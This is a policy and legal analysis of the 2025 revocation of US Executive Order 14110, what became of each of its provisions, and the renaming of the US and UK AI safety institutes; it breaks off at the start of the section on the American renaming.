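# The Revocation of US Executive Order 14110 and the Durability of Executive AI Commitments

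## How a US government commits itself on AI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It was the broadest action on AI safety the US government had yet taken. Among other things, it required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy or public health to give the government their safety test results before releasing them, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of his second inauguration.

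President Trump revoked Order 14110 with one line, item 59 of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled Biden-era orders and memoranda on subjects from vaccines to oil leases. Its statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but does not mention AI. The administration gave a reason specific to AI later that week, when it issued a second order and complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. Trump needed neither a vote in Congress nor a period of public comment to revoke Order 14110.

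### What an executive order is

An executive order is a signed, published instruction from the president to the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or grants a general power to issue such orders. Presidents have issued them since George Washington, and the practice is no longer in serious dispute.

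Issuing an executive order takes few steps. Under a 1962 order by President Kennedy, a draft goes first to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which collects comments from the agencies concerned. Justice Department lawyers then check its form and legality, and the president signs it. A president who skips these steps faces no legal penalty, and presidents have skipped them for some important orders. The Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to follow set steps before they issue rules, does not let courts review the president's own actions directly. All of this also applies to an order that revokes an earlier one.

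### Where its force comes from

An order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the president already holds. Some powers come from Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief and requires the president to execute the laws faithfully. Truman relied on his authority as commander in chief when he ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948. Congress delegates other powers by statute, and most orders on domestic matters need such a delegation. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president prioritize national defense contracts and allocate materials and facilities to them. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic.

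In *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden claimed general authority from "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", but he needed more specific authority to impose requirements on private companies. According to the law firm Sidley's *President Biden Signs Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, he delegated power under the Defense Production Act to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then require reports from AI developers. For cloud computing providers with foreign customers, Biden invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies with a foreign source.

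Courts can strike down an order that exceeds the legal authority it rests on. The usual test comes from a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court overturned Truman's seizure of most of the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

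The wording of a statute can decide whether an executive order stands. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not authorize the tariffs Trump had imposed by executive order (Howe 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*). The Act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. According to a 2025 estimate, importers had paid more than $200 billion in these tariffs.

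The ruling concerned tariffs and did not affect reporting duties like those in Biden's cloud provisions. But three of the six justices in the majority also said that Congress must be clear when it delegates decisions of vast economic or political significance. A president who tried to use an old emergency law to license frontier models (AI models at or near the most capable level of their time) would face that objection.

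### Whom it binds

An executive order binds officials, and it usually affects companies and citizens indirectly, through what those officials do under their own legal powers. Order 14110 did not cover the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members a president could at that time remove only for cause. Its definition of "agency" excluded them, and Biden only "encouraged" them to act.

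That distinction has since weakened. In June 2026 the Court held that a president may dismiss an FTC commissioner at will and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). In a separate case, the justices left a Federal Reserve governor in office for the time being. The ruling on the FTC may give future orders more weight with such agencies, but it also makes their AI policies easier for the next president to reverse.

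Two standard clauses at the end of Order 14110 limited it further. One made the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies could carry it out only with money Congress had approved. The other said that the order created no right enforceable in court, so a person whom an agency had failed to protect could not sue under the order alone.

### Why a signature is enough to end it

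Executive orders stay in force after the president who issued them leaves office, until a court strikes them down, Congress overrides them, or a president changes or revokes them. Richards notes that a president can normally revoke an inherited order at once, without consulting anyone.

Biden almost certainly could not have written the order in a way that made it harder to revoke. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that a president may practice self-restraint but cannot "choose to bind his successors by diminishing their powers". The case concerned the dismissal of officials on an accounting board, but the reasoning extends naturally to executive orders because each president receives the full executive power.

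Congress can make a policy permanent in a way that a president cannot. It wrote a series of executive orders on Russia sanctions into statute, and a president must now follow the procedure in that statute to lift them. Congress had done nothing similar for Order 14110 when Trump returned to office. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated to the president, but the president can veto the cancellation. By one count that Richards cites, Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

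### The ladder of instruments

An executive order is one of several forms in which the United States can commit itself on AI. The table lists the domestic forms first, then the international ones.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Companies or governments, by public promise | No one in law; reputation and politics supply the pressure | Whoever made the promise, at any time |
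| Guidance | An agency, or a White House office such as OMB | Officials at most; it has no legal force of its own over companies | The office that issued it, without public notice and comment |
| Executive order | The president | Executive branch officials; companies only through a power that a statute grants | Any later president, by signature; Congress, if the order rests on delegated power; the courts, if it lacks a legal basis |
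| Agency rule | An agency acting under a statute, normally after public notice and comment | The companies and people within the rule's terms, and the agency itself | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress; the courts |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Everyone within its terms, including the president | Congress, by a later statute; the courts, if it is unconstitutional |
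| Executive agreement | The president and a foreign government, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs | The United States under international law; its force in US courts varies | Usually the president; the position is less clear where Congress approved the agreement |
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | The United States under international law; some provisions need a further statute before US courts can enforce them | Disputed between the president and Congress |

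The United States makes most of its international commitments without the Senate's two-thirds vote, as Mulligan (2023) points out in *International Law and Agreements*. Some of these executive agreements rest on the president's authority alone. Others, called congressional-executive agreements, pass through both houses like an ordinary law. Governments also sign nonbinding instruments, such as joint declarations. These belong with the voluntary commitments, though Mulligan adds that they can carry real moral and political pressure to comply.

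Treaties are the hardest of these forms to make, but a treaty that was hard to join is not necessarily hard to leave. The Constitution "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", according to a congressional report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Withdrawal from International Agreements, & More from CRS*. Presidents and Congress have long argued over who has the power to end one.

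A single policy can also involve several levels of commitment. In Order 14110, Biden told some agencies to write guidance, others to propose rules, and diplomats to seek voluntary commitments abroad. Each product then had its own legal status, separate from the order's.

### Four ways a commitment can end

Durability is the likelihood that a measure stays in force and in use over a given period. A measure can lose its legal force, or keep it but no longer serve its original purpose. Commitments end in four ways: formal revocation, replacement, non-enforcement or loss of funds, and a change of purpose under the same legal form.

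The formal revocation of Order 14110 did not automatically undo everything done under it. By January 2025 agencies had finished much of the work that Biden had assigned, including reports and recommendations. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that these would probably stay in place unless agencies moved to replace them. Trump's own order also suggests this, since it instructed two White House officials to review everything done under the 78 revoked documents and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. That instruction would have had little purpose if revocation had already undone those actions. Order 14110 had also amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and in March 2025 Trump informed Congress that this emergency remained in effect.

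In a replacement, a new instrument covers the same subject as the old one, sometimes with the opposite aim. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush reversed it again in 2001, and Obama did so once more in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Guidance on AI was also replaced. Biden's directives required federal agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. Trump told the White House to revise and reissue those directives, Fortune reported. A replacement may keep much of the old text, so it is necessary to compare the two versions to see how much of the commitment remains.

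Non-enforcement and loss of funds are harder to see, because the order's text stays in place. In his first week in office Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step toward closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open fifteen years later, when the Congressional Research Service cited the order as one that did not achieve its aim. Congress can also deny an order funds. A 1943 order by President Franklin Roosevelt provided for a legal examining unit within the civil service, but between 1997 and 2009 Congress passed twelve appropriations laws that barred spending to set one up, as Richards records. A statute does not fully protect against loss of funds, because a government body that tests AI models needs money for staff and computing power every year, even if a statute created it.

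Changing an order's or institution's purpose while keeping its legal form leaves even less trace. Clinton's 1993 order on the review of new regulations is a mild example. George W. Bush kept the order under the same number but increased presidential control in 2007, when he extended parts of it to agency guidance and required every agency head to name a presidential appointee as regulatory policy officer. In AI policy, the case to examine is the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

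The ladder ranks instruments by who can cancel or rewrite them, so it is mainly a guide to the first two dangers. It is a much weaker guide to whether anyone will fund an instrument, enforce it, or keep it to its original aim.

### Which parts of a plan can depend on which instrument

Some parts of a plan for safe AI need to last longer than others. A one-off study of how AI might help someone build a biological weapon needs a president's support only until it is finished. A duty on developers to report dangerous capabilities needs to last longer, because the most dangerous models may arrive under a president who never supported the duty. Companies deciding whether to build a compliance team, and foreign governments deciding whether to match an American promise, also look past the next election. They need a credible commitment, which is a promise they have reason to believe because breaking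 it would be difficult or damaging.

An executive order can start all of these within months, which is much of its appeal in a field that moves faster than Congress. The question is which of them can safely continue to depend on an order alone, and which need a rule, a statute or an international agreement before anyone relies on them.

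## What Executive Order 14110 required and what became of each part

Order 14110 runs to 36 pages and consists mostly of instructions to officials, with deadlines of 30 days to a year. Only a few provisions applied to private companies. Most of the deadlines had passed by the time Trump revoked the order, almost fifteen months after it was issued. What became of each part depended largely on whether it required a single product or a continuing duty, and on whether officials had other legal authority to continue the work.

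### The reporting duty

In section 4.2(a), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register text defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these capabilities.

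Companies had to report their training plans and the related security measures, as well as who held the model's weights (the parameters that determine its outputs) and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication.

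Section 4.2 required companies to report test results, but it did not require them to run tests or to get official approval before a release. The order required the results only "on an ongoing basis", although news accounts described them as due before release.

Officials cannot easily tell in advance which models will be dangerous, so Biden set numerical triggers that applied until Commerce defined its own:

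| What triggered a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in total |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in total |
| Acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster | Machines in a single data center, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training |

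An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition. The model thresholds applied to the total number of operations in a training run, and the cluster threshold applied to operations per second. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model that reached the general threshold. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the run would take some weeks. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a model trained on genetic sequences can be hazardous at a much smaller size.

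The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets a president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a Federal Register notice, explains how Commerce applied this power to AI. The Act's definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure and homeland security, and makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment already use AI models. Commerce reasoned that the government therefore needed to know which companies were building the most capable models, how reliable those models were, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them, but no court ever tested this reasoning.

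On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies Commerce had identified. BIS held the Act's information powers under Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012 and Trump did not revoke in January 2025. The revocation of Order 14110 therefore ended the instruction to collect reports but not BIS's power to collect them.

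### The rule that would have made reporting regular

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have replaced the one-time survey with a permanent requirement to report regularly. Its announcement described the information as vital for ensuring that the AI models covered were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried a limited risk of misuse.

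Four times a year, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so for seven quarters in a row. BIS would keep the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires.

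BIS also proposed to adjust the thresholds, according to the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that all of a cluster's machines be in a single data center, which mattered because developers can link several sites for one training run. BIS left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

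BIS estimated that the rule would have applied at first to between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, and would have taken them 5,000 hours of work a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS also said that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", though it expected the number of companies covered to grow.

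The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced Commerce's spring list of pending rules, which still included the reporting rule at the final rule stage. That is weak evidence that Commerce intended to finish it, since agencies often leave dormant proposals on such lists. BIS had cited Order 14110 as one of the rule's three legal bases, so it would at least have had to rewrite that part. The other two, the Defense Production Act and Order 13603, did not depend on Biden's order.

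### Checks on foreign cloud customers

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) covered cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, a model met this description if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the threshold in the table. Foreign companies that resold US cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities, payment methods and internet addresses.

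Biden was extending a policy that Trump had started. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Order 13984, which told Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud providers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers for theft or espionage and moving on before investigators could trace them. Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. Most commenters warned about the cost, and some doubted that the checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to evade them.

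Commerce combined both presidents' instructions in one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024. The reporting duty would have applied whenever a provider had "knowledge" of a relevant training run. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology Sectors* points out that this term covered willful blindness as well as actual knowledge, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to check.

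Comments closed in April 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office nine months later. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which was based on a copy from March 2025.

The revocation removed the mandate for two parts of this proposal, the reports on foreign training runs and the checks by resellers, because both rested on Order 14110. The basic identity checks rested on Order 13984, which Trump himself had issued and which stayed in force. The national emergency over cyberattacks that supported both orders also stayed in force, as Trump confirmed in a letter to Congress. Commerce could still require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but it no longer had instructions to ask what those customers were training.

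### Standards work at NIST

In section 4.1, Biden gave NIST, the standards agency within Commerce, 270 days to write several documents. These included a companion on secure software development and a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organizations identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Biden also asked for red-team testing guidelines, test environments, and an initiative to create benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities.

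NIST published final versions of both companions on 26 July 2024, the day they were due. Guidance from its US AI Safety Institute on managing the misuse of dual-use models was still in its second draft in January 2025.

None of this work needed the president's power to compel anyone, because NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the revocation did not withdraw any of the published documents. The AI Risk Management Framework was even less exposed to the revocation, because the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had directed NIST to produce it, and NIST issued it in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows the Act as current law and includes Order 14110 only in a note recording its revocation.

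### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA by mail, and a malicious buyer could use it to assemble a dangerous virus. Biden argued in section 4.4(b) that AI could substantially increase this risk. He gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to write a framework that would encourage DNA suppliers to screen customers and the sequences they ordered.

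Biden relied on federal funding to get suppliers to follow the framework. Agencies that fund life-sciences research were to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it, so a supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore it. NIST was to develop technical standards for the screening, and the Department of Homeland Security was to test whether the screening worked.

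The White House office published the framework in April 2024. The funding condition was due to take effect in April 2025 and was still on course three months after Trump returned to office. On 5 May 2025 he signed Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August without a new text, leaving the existing framework in doubt. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had proposed a stricter policy, with an enforced screening requirement for all institutions with federal research funding. The 2024 framework had relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

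### The government's own use of AI

Section 10.1 covered how federal agencies use AI themselves, for example in deciding who receives a benefit. The president can direct agencies on this without new legislation, and Congress had already asked for guidance on it in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022.

Biden gave OMB, the White House budget office, 150 days to issue guidance on federal agencies' use of AI. The guidance had to require a Chief AI Officer in each agency, governance boards in the largest ones, and minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The safeguards he suggested included public consultation, data quality checks, tests for discrimination, notice to the people affected, and a human who could reconsider decisions. He also discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI, which weakens the later charge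 that the order was hostile to the technology.

OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 on the deadline, 28 March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the safeguards to an AI system or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. In autumn 2024, OMB issued a second memorandum, M-24-18, with rules for buying AI. By the time of the revocation, agencies had put this part of Order 14110 into practice more fully than any other.

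### Reports, boards and a secret annex

Many of the remaining tasks were one-off. The Treasury reported on AI and cybersecurity in banks in March 2024, and Homeland Security reported on AI and weapons of mass destruction that spring. In July Commerce advised against immediate restrictions on models whose weights anyone can download. The National Academies, a body of scientific advisers outside the government, published their study of AI and biological risks in March 2025, two months after the revocation. The Defense Department had contracted for the study on Biden's instructions, and revoking the order did not cancel the contract.

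Standing bodies fared worse. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board of outside advisers. In the first days of the new administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board.

Biden had also asked for a national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which he signed in October 2024 with a classified annex. It was a separate presidential document and was not on Trump's list of revocations. Trump told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind, according to the White House text of Order 14148.

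### From revocation to replacement

Trump revoked Order 14110 in Order 14148 but put nothing in its place. He issued a replacement, Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025. Its text is little more than a page long (Federal Register, 2025). It sets a new policy, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and takes its definition of AI from the same statute as Biden's order.

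The president's science adviser, the new special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser had to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110. They were to identify any action that was, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind that action, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

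When agencies could not undo an action immediately, Trump required them to grant "all available exemptions" until they could. A rule that takes a year to repeal can therefore lose much of its effect in the first week if its text allows exemptions. Commerce's proposed cloud rule included an exemption procedure, so Commerce could have weakened it this way had it been in force.

Order 14179 also gave OMB 60 days to revise memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

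### The old and new memoranda compared

On 3 April 2025, ten days after its deadline, OMB replaced M-24-10, on the use of AI, with M-25-21, and M-24-18, on buying AI, with M-25-22. The new titles refer to "accelerating" use and "efficient" acquisition, but the structure of the memos changed much less than their titles did.

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Chief AI Officer in each agency | Kept |
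| Oversight within large agencies | AI governance board | Kept |
| AI that needs safeguards | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Basic test for that category | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, or effects on safety | Largely kept |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Kept |
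| Trained staff and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Discrimination | Agencies must assess effects on equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination | Separate duty removed; the impact assessment still covers civil rights and privacy |
| People whom a decision harms | Notice, human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out | Human review and appeal kept; separate duties on notice and opting out removed |
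| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | One year from issue, in April 2026 |
| If an agency cannot comply | Stop using the system or obtain a waiver | Kept |

Purchasing rules followed a similar pattern. In M-25-22, OMB kept protections against dependence on a single supplier and limits on suppliers' use of government data to train their products, and added a preference for American AI. A further order in July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that met new standards of ideological neutrality.

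The new deadline may have had the largest immediate effect of any change in the table. The safeguards in Biden's memorandum had come due four months before OMB replaced it. Trump's memorandum gave agencies another year to document that they were applying the safeguards, so agencies that had missed the first deadline gained sixteen months in total. Agencies that had already done the work had little reason to undo it.

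This part of the order lasted for two reasons. Congress had called for this kind of guidance by statute, so OMB could not simply abolish it. Both presidents also wanted agencies to adopt AI, which is difficult if the public or agency staff distrust it. In December 2020, Trump had signed an order on trustworthy AI in government, and Biden had built on it.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The plan has no legal force of its own, so most of its recommendations needed a further order, rule or budget decision.

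The Action Plan presents the end of Order 14110 as an achievement and describes the order as the first sign of an onerous regulatory regime, but it returns to several of the order's subjects. It calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework, which means the administration expected agencies and companies to keep using the framework. It also calls for government experts to evaluate the most capable models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The plan does not revive the compulsory reports through which Biden had tried to learn about those risks, and relies on cooperation with developers instead.

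### What survived

The table groups the main parts of Order 14110 by what happened to them in the first months after the revocation. Some provisions appear in more than one row because their components had different outcomes.

| Fate | Parts of the order |
|---|---|
| Ended at once | The instruction to Commerce to collect reports from developers and cluster owners; the Homeland Security advisory board, through a separate dismissal of its members |
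| Never finished | The quarterly reporting rule; reports on foreign training runs; identity checks by foreign cloud resellers; NIST's guidance on misuse |
| Rewritten | The two OMB memoranda; the DNA screening framework, which Trump ordered replaced in May 2025 |
| Already completed | The survey of January 2024; NIST's companions on generative AI and secure software; reports on banking, weapons and open-weight models |
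| Surviving on a separate legal basis | The AI Risk Management Framework (2020 Act); the power to survey companies (Defense Production Act and Order 13603); identity checks for direct cloud customers, still only proposed (Order 13984); public lists of how agencies use AI (Advancing American AI Act) |

The first two rows contain every compulsory duty on private companies except the identity checks that Trump had ordered himself. The work that lasted was mostly voluntary for companies, or applied only to the government.

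### The infrastructure order that outlived it

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed a second major order on AI, Executive Order 14141. In it, he told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land that private companies could lease for very large AI data centers. The companies had to pay for construction and bring enough new clean power to match the data centers' electricity use.

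Trump did not revoke this order on his first day. His list of revocations that day included an order that Biden had signed two days after this one, on hiring former AmeriCorps members, so lack of time does not explain the omission. He also left it off a second list in March, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. His administration did not publicly explain why, but the most likely reason is that he shared the order's main aim. The day after his inauguration, he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a data center project that they valued at up to $500 billion. In April, the Energy Department named 16 possible data center sites on its own land.

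Trump revoked Order 14141 on 23 July 2025, just over six months after Biden signed it and the same day he published the Action Plan. The revocation was part of Order 14318, on faster permits for data centers. Trump kept the central idea of Order 14141, the offer of federal land, but dropped the clean-power conditions and extended the faster permits to gas, coal and nuclear equipment for the sites. He could have revoked either Biden order with a signature on his first day, so he treated them differently because of what they required.

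### The reasons given, and the replies

Trump had promised the revocation well before the election. The Republican Party platform of July 2024 committed the party to repealing Biden's "dangerous Executive Order" on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The platform called for AI development based on free speech and "human flourishing", a phrase that reappeared in the policy section of Order 14179. That order's purpose section repeats both complaints, describing Biden's policies as barriers to innovation and calling for AI free of "engineered social agendas".

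Others had made similar arguments since 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said a draft of Order 14110 created "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The US Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry groups NetChoice and the Software and Information Industry Association also criticized it.

The quarterly rule would have taken a few of the world's richest companies about 5,000 hours a year in total, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about burden. The order did not require licenses for advanced models or ban any uses of AI, although some industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had supported licensing. It also included measures to speed up visas for AI specialists. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, 69% of voters and 64% of Republicans supported the order.

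A better version of the complaint is that the rule could have expanded. Commerce could change the reporting thresholds without a new order, so a rule for 15 companies might have come to cover many more. BIS would have asked the detailed questions, and the proposal did not limit them to the listed topics. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", and a leak could have exposed a company's plans to its rivals. Critics could also fairly ask whether Congress meant a defense production law to support permanent monitoring of software developers. These are arguments for a narrower rule or a clear statute, but the administration proposed neither in January 2025.

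The complaint about ideology had a firmer basis in the order's text. Biden had made equity and civil rights one of its eight guiding principles, and his officials wrote tests for discrimination into the rules for agencies. OMB removed those tests in 2025 but kept most of the other rules. The complaint did not apply to the reporting duty, which concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Trump's revocation of the order covered both the equity provisions and the reporting duty.

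### Did the revocation change much?

There is a good case that the revocation changed little. Agencies had already delivered most of the reports and standards, and it did not erase them. OMB kept most of its safeguards. The two rules that would have bound companies were unfinished, so no company was released from a final regulation. In September 2024, BIS estimated that possibly no company had yet crossed the reporting thresholds.

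This argument is persuasive about the work agencies had finished but much weaker about the duties meant to continue. The government had conducted one survey, in January 2024, and its value declined with each new generation of models. Officials could no longer expect to hear about large training runs up to six months in advance. Commerce still had the power to demand the results of safety tests, but it no longer had instructions to do so. The loss was small at first and grew as more developers approached the threshold. Trump began to rebuild federal oversight of advanced models only in 2026, with Order 14409.

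The slow pace of work under Biden is partly to blame. The cloud proposal began with a January 2021 order and was still unfinished four years later. For the reporting rule, Commerce took seven and a half months to move from its survey to a proposal, which left four months to read the comments and issue a final text before the inauguration. Because Commerce didn't finish, the new administration only had to stop working on the rule. Repealing a final rule would have required a new rulemaking, and officials would have needed a lawful ground for exempting companies in the meantime.

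## The renaming of the US and UK AI safety institutes

The revocation of Order 14110 left the US AI Safety Institute in place, because Biden's Commerce Department had set it up separately under its existing powers. Less than five months later, Trump's Commerce Secretary renamed the institute and gave it a new list of tasks. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Neither government had to revoke anything, and both bodies continued to test AI models. Whether they still serve their original purpose depends on what they test and publish, and on who directs them.

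### How the two institutes began

In April 2023 the British government created a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. That November, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes the institute as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute would study the most advanced AI systems, including open-source ones, and that its work would cover "both AI safety and security".

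The British institute, which calls itself AISI, recruited quickly. According to its own progress reports, it took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and by May it had more than 30 people on its technical team.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Order 14110, while she was in Britain for the same summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST and relied on NIST's general authority to do research and write voluntary standards. In March 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for it, a small fraction of what Britain had set aside. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the American body as "tiny" in November 2026.

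Both institutes depended on developers to hand over models voluntarily, and neither could compel a company to act. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access and findings, and exchange staff.

### Paris, Munich and the British renaming

The change of emphasis became public at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned other governments against excessive regulation. A British government spokesperson gave a different reason, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The declaration was not legally binding, so the refusals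 had no direct effect on either institute, but they showed which arguments about AI each government was now willing to make in public.

Three days later, on 14 February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on uses of AI in public services and science, as part of the government's growth plan. The institute was testing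 Anthropic's models at the time.

In the same announcement Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". He repeated the point to Parliament on 24 February, in a statement reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). He said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter that day to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Bias was no longer in the institute's remit, and he wrote that his own department was dealing with it through other programs, including a competition for technical and social remedies for discrimination. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He ended by writing that Britain must not ignore the possibility of harm "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The risk of losing control of AI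 remained in the institute's remit.

### The American renaming

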